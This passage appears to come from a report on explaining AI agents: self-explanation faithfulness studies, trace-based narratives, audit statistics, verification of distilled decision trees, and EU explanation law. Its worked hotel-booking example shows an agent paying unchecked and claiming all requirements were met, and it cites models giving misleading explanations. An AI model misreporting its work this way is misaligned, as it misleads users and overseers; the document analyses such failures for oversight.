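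Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two facts, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers scored the improvement as

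(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The score is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removes. For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of errors, depending on the model, which raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points. They also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. Models therefore seem to have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks. The same conclusions held for the models' stated reasoning.

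However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although its explanation would have led people to predict that it would drive on again.

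The predictors in this study were language models, and people may learn much less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to a follow-up question. When the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

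Explanations worked best when they stated a rule that also answered the follow-up question. But they could mislead people. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a participant to predict wrongly that the model would call police work dangerous.

Language models that did a similar task gained an average of 15 to 32 percentage points from explanations. On the questions that people also answered, a model's predictions matched theirs about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Mayne and colleagues' results therefore can't replace a test with people. Step-by-step reasoning was also no more useful to the models than a short explanation written after the answer, so there is little reason to expect lay people to benefit from reading pages of it.

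### Agreement between a decision and its explanation

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, who also developed the SySLLM summaries, measure whether a model's explanation depends on the same parts of the question as its answer. The method has three steps:

1. Use LIME to score how much each word of the question made the model's answer more likely.
2. Score the same words by how much they made the model's explanation more likely.
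3. Rank the words in both lists and compare the rankings.

The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

Here m is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two rankings are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose a question has four words that matter, ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 for the answer and 2, 1, 3, 4 for the explanation. The squared differences add up to 2, so the agreement is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

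Real explanations scored far lower. Two small Llama models answering multiple-choice questions averaged between 0.11 and 0.22, with little difference between right and wrong answers. Training the models to prefer their more consistent explanations raised one average from 0.18 to 0.21. People rated explanations from before and after the training as almost equally plausible, at 2.92 and 2.88 out of 3, so readers can't be expected to notice the difference in consistency.

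A serious weakness of the measure is that it depends on how the words are scored. With a gradient-based method instead of LIME, the averages were between 0.39 and 0.46. When each method picked the most consistent of five explanations, the two chose the same one only about 20% of the time, as often as they would by chance. Training on one method's scores also did little to improve the other's.

Admoni's doctoral summary treats this kind of agreement as faithfulness, while the 2025 paper more cautiously calls it self-consistency. Self-consistency is the better term because an explanation can depend on the same words as the answer and still make a false claim about those words. Computing time is another obstacle for agents. A version based on SHAP takes more than four minutes per question, so checking 59 actions would take about four hours, even if each action were as short as a multiple-choice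 question.

### From a trace to a narrative

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, avoid asking the agent for its reasons. Their method compares what the agent did with what it had evidence for at the time:

1. Convert the log into a standard list of steps, and keep what the agent wrote separate from what its tools returned.
2. Have a language model split the user's goal into requirements that someone can check one at a time.
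3. At each step, have a language model propose which requirements the agent treats as settled, judging by its next action, and which ones the log supports so far. Each proposal must point to a specific entry in the log.
4. Discard proposals that point to a missing entry or the wrong kind of entry. A program with fixed rules then compares the agent's conduct with the evidence and gives each requirement a label.
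5. Have a language model write a short account of each step and an overall summary. It receives only the finished report from steps 1 to 4, not the original log.

The method distinguishes internal evidence, which the agent produces itself (such as its notes or search terms), from external evidence, which comes from outside the agent (such as a web page or an error message).

Suppose a wheelchair user asks an agent to book a hotel room in Leeds for Friday night, for at most £90, with breakfast, step-free access and free cancellation. The log contains three steps:

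1. The agent searches a booking site for rooms in Leeds on Friday. The site lists a room at the Station Hotel that night for £84, including breakfast.
2. The agent searches for "Station Hotel breakfast", and the hotel's page confirms that breakfast is included. The agent then writes itself a note: "The Station Hotel has step-free access."
3. The agent pays for the room and tells the user, "I've booked a room that meets all your requirements."

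By paying, the agent treats all five requirements as settled. Just before the payment, they have these labels:

| Requirement | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday night | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| At most £90 | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| Breakfast | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| Step-free access | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Free cancellation | No | No | Ungrounded |

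The remaining four labels are for requirements that the agent does not yet treat as settled. After step 1, the site had already shown that breakfast was included, but the agent still looked it up, so the label at that point is "missed external evidence". If the information had been only in the agent's notes, the label would be "missed internal evidence", and if it had been both on the site and in the notes, "missed recognition". If the agent had looked for the cancellation terms before paying, that requirement would have been a "genuine gap", which doesn't count as a mismatch because an agent that looks something up is acting as if it doesn't know the answer.

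A narrative based on these labels might read: "The agent booked a room at the Station Hotel for Friday at £84, with breakfast. It wrote that the hotel has step-free access, but no website it consulted confirmed this. It did not check whether cancellation is free." This is more useful to the customer than the agent's own message because it shows her what to ask the hotel.

Vineis and colleagues' rules are too generous in counting "self grounded" as a match between conduct and evidence when the only evidence is the agent's own statement. For someone who needs step-free access, an unconfirmed note may be worse than an obvious gap, so an auditor should treat that label as a warning.

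The fixed rules also apply only after a language model has listed the requirements and found the evidence. If the model left free cancellation off the list, nobody could tell from the labels that the agent had never checked it.

### How well the reports matched the traces

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces. Three agents answered 116 questions from GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants that often require tools, and two of the agents also answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several sources.

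For 32 of the traces, people read the original log and filled in the same kind of report by hand, with one entry for each requirement at each step. The score is the share of these entries that the generated report got completely right. A single wrong label or piece of evidence makes an entry wrong. For comparison, the researchers asked the same language model to write the entire report in one go.

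| Agent | Traces checked | Step-by-step method | Direct prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, which alternates reasoning and tool use | 12 | 0.904 | 0.075 |
| Plan-and-act, which plans, acts and reviews the result | 12 | 0.842 | 0.057 |
| TRAIL, from a public collection of traces | 8 | 0.644 | 0.046 |

The strict scoring explains part of this gap. Of the directly prompted reports, 74% scored zero, and a report could score zero even if it was roughly right. But the same standard applied to the step-by-step reports, and those on the ReAct agent scored just as well for traces of more than 30 steps.

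TRAIL's lower score means that more than a third of the entries contained some error. This may be because the TRAIL traces mostly record the agent's internal reasoning and don't show its tool calls explicitly. If so, the log's quality limits the explanation more than the log's length does.

People also rated the narratives, giving a positive overall rating to 97% of those from the full method. This fell to 55% when the same narrator worked from a directly prompted report, and to 31% when a language model explained the raw trace without a report. Raters found 73% of the narratives written directly from the trace reasonably complete, but judged 46% of them unfaithful to it. A lay reader, who has only the narrative, would see that it seems complete without noticing the errors.

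Direct prompting also produced no narrative for 99 of the 548 traces, even with up to 20 attempts each. Some traces were too long for the model to process. The ratings exclude these failures, so they slightly overstate how well direct prompting performed.

The researchers also had another language model rate the narratives. Of 23 direct narratives that both the model and people rated, the model gave 83% a positive overall rating and people gave 22%. The model did better when it could check narratives against the structured report, identifying 14 of the 16 that people had judged unfaithful.

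All of these traces come from agents answering questions. They didn't have to pay for anything, send a message or delete a file, so the booking example goes beyond what the researchers tested. The people who checked the reports also filled in the method's form, so a high score shows that the form was filled in correctly but not whether it covers what a customer wants to know. The study didn't test whether lay readers could use the narratives to catch an agent's mistake.

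The method also reports what the agent did, not what inside the model caused it. The trace shows that the agent paid without checking the cancellation terms, but not why. The agent may have lost track of the last item in a long request, or its training may have rewarded finishing quickly. Finding out would require rerunning the agent with a shorter request or with the items in a different order. The labels also don't establish that a claim is true. If the booking site showed the wrong price, "at most £90" would still count as externally grounded.

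### How much to show, and when

Several studies cited in *From Review to Reuse* (2026) found that showing more of an agent's execution can make its behaviour harder to understand. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three shorter displays with 12 people, most of whom had taken part in their first study. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this in 39% of cases with a flowchart of its actions, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Participants used the displays on different tasks, so these figures allow only a rough comparison.

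The flowchart's weakness is that an outline of sensible steps can hide the one step the agent carried out badly. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. But people also felt lost when a display gave them no sense of the process. They used the checklist together with the full log more often than the other displays.

The researchers then linked the checklist to the log and tested this version on 12 new people. Those who spotted an error did so about 40 seconds faster than with the ordinary log. Overall accuracy was 77%, compared with 73%, a difference the researchers don't consider meaningful. But when people wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident than with the ordinary log (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6).

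The green ticks may have contributed to the problem. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement got a tick whenever the agent had stated that it was met, whether or not it was. Vineis and colleagues' labels could help. A screen for the hotel booking could show a tick only for requirements with external evidence and put "the agent's note only" beside step-free access.

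People particularly valued the list of assumptions. They also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, which a list of completed actions tends not to show. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich make the related suggestion that a claim about results, such as "All tests pass", should link to the action that checked it, and that the screen should mark the claim if no action did.

Another solution is to show detail in layers. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, a display for coding agents that shows the whole task first, then a card for each part, and finally the individual actions. If the user redirects the agent partway through, the new course branches from the old one. Layers save time only if the top one shows where to look, so it should flag any missing evidence.

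When people get an explanation matters as much as how detailed it is. *From Review to Reuse* cites research that found developers rarely watch coding agents live and mostly review the work afterwards. A later review is fine for code that someone can still change, but it comes too late if the agent has already paid for a room.

Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, argue that agents should explain their planned steps before they start, especially when mistakes are costly, so that users can correct a misunderstanding. During or after the task, agents should point out what they are unsure of and what they have assumed. If several agents share the work, users also need to know how those agents reached agreement. People may trust a result because three agents agree on it, without realizing that all three relied on the same website. Jang and Sundar offer no new data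 for these proposals. They also warn that too much explanation can overwhelm people and suggest letting users choose what they see and when.

Leaving explanations entirely to the user's choice is risky, though, because a customer who has switched them off won't know when she needs one. A reasonable default is for the agent to interrupt once before any step that is hard to undo. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study welcomed questions from the agent, and some wanted them all at once. For the booking, the agent could pause before paying and show two lines: "No website confirmed step-free access" and "Cancellation terms not checked".

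Zhu and colleagues propose judging such explanations by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures. They also point out that few working systems keep detailed logs of intermediate steps. The two lines can't be written without those logs. A company that keeps them could test the booking screen by planting an unmet requirement and counting how many customers stop the payment.

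## Audits and legal duties to explain

A screen that helps a customer decide whether to pay for a hotel room may be of little use to an auditor, who has to reach a conclusion that other people can check. The agent's owner often hopes for a particular conclusion. A clear explanation from the owner isn't enough, because people have built classifiers that make discriminatory decisions but produce harmless-looking explanations.

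### From explanation to evidence

Suppose a depot tells an auditor that "the robot never leaves without enough battery". Nobody could refute this, because "enough" might mean enough to reach the customer or enough to get home. A more specific claim is that whenever the robot chooses "go", it has at least 2 units of battery per block of distance in dry weather and 4 in rain. The auditor can test this by giving the robot less battery than this and watching whether it leaves, since a single departure would refute the claim.

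She also has to record which policy she tested. If the policy is a file, she can compute its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. If the policy on the robots in the street has the same hash, her results apply to those robots. If the depot retrains its robots every week, someone has to repeat the audit each time.

This is harder with a language-model agent. The company that supplies the model may update it without changing its name, and the agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and stored notes. An auditor can record all of these and rerun a fixed set of tasks later, though similar answers don't prove that the model hasn't changed. Zhu and colleagues warn that hidden reasoning undermines audits in regulated fields, and they list verifiable logs among the safeguards agents will need in critical settings.

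### Auditing the battery claim

The delivery robot has 200 possible states, and in 80 of them the battery is too low for the round trip. To check the claim that the robot always charges in those states, an auditor who can run the policy should try all 80. If the robot charges every time, the claim is true for this simplified robot. A real robot carries different loads and works in varied weather, so its auditor has to choose which situations to test.

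The auditor can check a random sample of trips. Suppose she checks 300 and finds no departure with too little battery. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% for p = 1%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trips with no failures is 3/n.

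The depot claimed that the robot never fails, but a 1% limit on the failure rate still allows up to ten breakdowns a day in a fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day. To lower the limit to one trip in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 sampled trips without a failure.

Random samples can also miss a rare fault. Suppose the robot's only mistake is to leave with 19 units on a wet 5-block trip that needs 20. If all states are equally common, 300 random draws have a 22% chance of missing this state, whereas testing each of the 200 states once would be certain to find the fault. The calculation also assumes that the trips are independent and typical of the robot's future work. If all 300 come from a dry month, they don't show how the robot behaves in rain.

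For each trip, she should write down what the company's explanation predicts before she looks at what the robot did. The explanation's accuracy is separate from the robot's safety. A safe robot can come with a misleading explanation, such as the tree with thresholds of 8 and 20. If the robot runs on the tree with thresholds of 4 and 10 and the company publishes that tree, the explanation is completely accurate, but the robot breaks down in 22 states.

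The auditor should also search deliberately for serious mistakes, starting just below the battery level at which the robot should switch from charging to going. For the ten combinations of distance and weather, the auditor would test battery levels of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 units on dry trips and 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19 on wet ones. The tree with thresholds of 4 and 10 fails four of these ten tests. Ten tests are enough only if a robot that charges at one battery level also charges at every lower level, which may not be true of a neural network.

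The agent's action values can point to other states where mistakes do serious harm, but they may be wrong in the same places as the policy, so it is useful to check them against breakdown records and with staff who know the streets. For example, the robot leaves on a dry trip of 4 blocks with exactly 8 units, so one closed road can strand it. The claim would still be true as worded, and the auditor should report both that and the risk of stranding.

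The 1% calculation is valid only for random samples, so she can't include hand-picked tests in it. The report should include both results. For a depot where staff plug the robots in every night, it might read "no failures in 300 random trips, and four failures in ten difficult tests".

### Proving a property of a tree

Testing checks only the situations that someone tried. Formal verification proves that a property holds in every situation a mathematical model allows. Decision trees suit this well because each leaf covers a region with simple boundaries and gives one action.

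Bastani and colleagues used it on VIPER's tree for a simplified Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen:

1. They wrote the tree and the movement of the ball as one large formula.
2. They stated the property to prove, that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves up or down by at least 1 unit per step, so 40 steps are enough for the slowest ball. If every such ball returns, the same reasoning applies again from its new position, and the paddle never misses.
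3. They had a program called Z3 search for a starting position that breaks the property. If none exists, the property is proved.

Z3 found a case near the edge of the screen where the paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball. The tree had played perfectly in the researchers' tests, but that can't rule out a rare loss. By the 3/n rule, even 50 perfect games in a row would show only that a player loses fewer than about 6% of games. The researchers found they could fix the problem by adding a question at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

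Such a proof is only as reliable as the model it assumes. Bastani and colleagues proved that a one-question tree keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart, but only for the first ten steps and with simplified physics. They had no equations for the original Atari Pong, so they couldn't prove that their tree wins. Instead, they calculated how far the observations could change before the tree chose a different action. This took about three seconds per situation. A tool for neural networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

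Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, applied verification to a team of five simulated drones that exchange coded messages and try to reach three targets without colliding. They copied each drone's network into a decision tree of about 1,800 questions, with at most 15 used for a single decision. They then checked 18 properties using PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events. Sixteen properties met the required levels, including all five safety properties. The calculated probability of a collision during a run was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%.

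The full team was too complex to check at once, so the researchers checked pairs of drones and added up the probabilities. They estimated how the other drones would behave from 1,000 recorded runs, and acknowledge that the results are therefore not strict guarantees. For seven drones, they calculate that errors in these estimates could add up to 1.68 percentage points, but conclude that the total would still be well below 1%, which can't be right because 1.68 is already more than 1. Their simulations, however, put the figure at only 0.38%.

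A tree with 1,800 questions is also far too long for a lay person to follow. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors extract the parts that lead to likely collisions, which have 8 to 15 nodes. Most people would still need those parts translated into plain language.

### A proof about a copy

A proof about a surrogate tree does not cover the network it imitates, and a fault found in the tree may not exist in the network. Bastani and colleagues found a starting position from which their tree failed. The original network did not fail from that position, but they had no way of knowing whether it would fail from others.

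Farooq and Iqbal tried to connect the two with a formula. If a tree disagrees with the network in a share ε of situations and a run lasts H steps, then

probability of failure for the network ≤ probability of failure for the tree + H × ε

Their trees disagreed with the networks 2.1% of the time, and a run lasts up to 200 steps. The limit is therefore 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. No probability can be higher than 1, so this limit rules out nothing, and the researchers call it "vacuous". To guarantee a collision rate below 1%, the trees would have to disagree with the networks in no more than 35 of every million situations.

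The researchers therefore ran the original networks in 10,000 simulated episodes. Collisions occurred in 0.2%, close to the 0.3% calculated for the trees. The difference in performance was larger, with the networks reaching all three targets in 48.2% of runs and the trees in 43.8%. Most disagreements between the networks and the trees occurred in crowded areas, but few were close to a collision, which may explain why the collision rates matched better. These simulations are good evidence about the networks, but they cover only a sample of possible situations, and the drones always started from random positions. Drones that start close together might collide more often.

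### Using the readable model itself

The problem disappears if the readable model makes the decisions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She points out that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model in every case, nobody would need the original. If it is wrong about one decision in ten, the people affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

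Rudin disputes the common assumption that readable models perform worse, at least for data with meaningful features such as age or number of convictions. In one of her examples, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. She proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well.

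Some results for agents support her. The power-grid tree ran the grid better than the network it was copied from, and Bastani and colleagues could repair their Pong tree by adding one question. The delivery robot doesn't need a network, since one question about spare energy gives the best action in every state.

One reply to Rudin is that some tasks have no good readable policy. When a decision tree with a thousand questions controlled the simulated walking robot, it got less than half the reward that the neural network did, and nobody has a short list of rules that can write software or book a hotel. Rudin's examples are mostly single decisions, which are easier to handle with readable models.

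People can also miss mistakes in a readable model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its serious errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

The philosopher Alex John London goes further in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and London argues that proven accuracy should matter more than explanations. His argument is convincing when someone can run large trials under realistic conditions. It is much less convincing for rare, harmful failures, because even a long series of tests may not trigger one. The case for a readable policy is therefore strongest when the policy performs about as well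 as the network and a rare mistake would do serious harm.

### The GDPR and the credit score case

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 concerns fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as a refusal of credit. Article 15(1)(h) gives that person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this required a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual decision.

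Case C-203/22 arose when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that people in this position can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result.

The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

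The Court's suggestion closely resembles a counterfactual statement. But a company that takes its counterfactuals from a surrogate should worry about the words "actually applied", because the surrogate's principles may not be the ones used to decide the case. There can also be several true counterfactuals, as there were three for the robot's wet trip, and a company could give only the one that suits it best.

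Many decisions by agents fall outside this right. A late parcel is unlikely to count as a significant effect, so the robot's customer probably has no claim to an explanation under the GDPR. A job applicant rejected by an agent without human involvement has a much stronger case.

### The AI Act and its dates

The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers who develop AI systems and the deployers who use them. Its strictest rules concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I.

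Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" (Holistic AI, *Article 13*). Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice faults, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it.

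Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by a decision the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human makes using the system's output.

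The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only to some of the uses listed in Annex III. It excludes safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Decoded*. If an agent that manages a power grid cut off a street's electricity, the residents could not use Article 86 to ask why. The right also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, and an article published by AlgoSoc argues that it may remain secondary to the GDPR. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants explanations under Article 86 to be good enough for people to challenge a decision.

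The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the high-risk rules. These are the dates as of December 2026:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, for uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, for products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | 2 August 2026, but probably without effect until 2 December 2027 |

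The EU did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86. But the article concerns high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the EU postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is doubtful that anyone can rely on Article 86.

If a provider has put at least one unit of a model on the market before the high-risk rules apply, the Act covers that model only after a significant change to its design. An employer could therefore use an older hiring system for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Resolving a dispute about whether retraining an agent is a significant change would depend on version records, which an auditor also needs.

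The delivery robot falls under different rules because the 2026 regulation moved machinery to a part of Annex I where Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly. The European Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. Even then, software used only for efficiency or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a robot that stops on a level crossing is dangerous, while one that runs out of battery on a pavement may only be a nuisance.

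The regulation also strengthens the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI. The Office oversees most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, including many language-model agents. It can order companies to provide access to these systems and explain them, and it can appoint outside auditors. It can also fine companies that give it misleading information, so a company could now be fined for inventing a plausible reason for its agent's behaviour.

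What counts as sufficiently transparent is still unclear. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the official technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management in companies.

### Matching methods to duties

The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* links explanation techniques to several parts of Article 13 but doesn't prescribe any particular technique. The table below matches each method to the wording of the rules. These matches are an interpretation, since the Court's ruling was about a credit score, not an agent.

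| Method | Where it could help | What someone must check |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree that makes the decisions | Articles 13 and 14; the GDPR and Article 86 if people see their own path in plain words | This tree is the version in use |
| Surrogate tree | Article 13, as a rough guide | Where it disagrees with the agent, and why |
| Summary of behaviour | Articles 13 and 14, for abilities and limits | It includes rare failures |
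| Ordinary-language reason | The GDPR and Article 86 | The reason comes from the actual decision process |
| Counterfactual statement | The GDPR and Article 86 | The agent itself acts differently after the change |
| Comparison of consequences | Article 14, for deciding whether to override | The simulator is realistic |
| Attention or saliency map | Article 14, for finding faults | Changing the marked part changes the action |
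| LIME or SHAP chart | Articles 13 and 14, for trained staff | The results come from the real model and are stable |
| Report based on an execution trace | Article 86, for the system's role in a decision | The log is complete and unaltered |

Most people will need an explanation that combines the reason for a recommendation, what would have changed it, and who made the final decision. Suppose an agent screens job applications, and a recruiter rejects a nurse on its recommendation. A useful explanation might read: "The system recommended rejection because it found no proof of your nursing registration. With that document, it would have recommended an interview. A recruiter read the recommendation and made the final decision." The nurse can immediately check whether she uploaded the document.

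An auditor can check the rest. The execution trace should show whether the agent opened all the applicant's files, and the employer's records should show whether the recruiter opened the application or only clicked "confirm". To test the counterfactual, the auditor adds the missing registration and runs the same version of the agent again. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the auditor should repeat the test many times with and without the registration. If the agent recommends an interview in half of the runs either way, the missing registration wasn't the reason.
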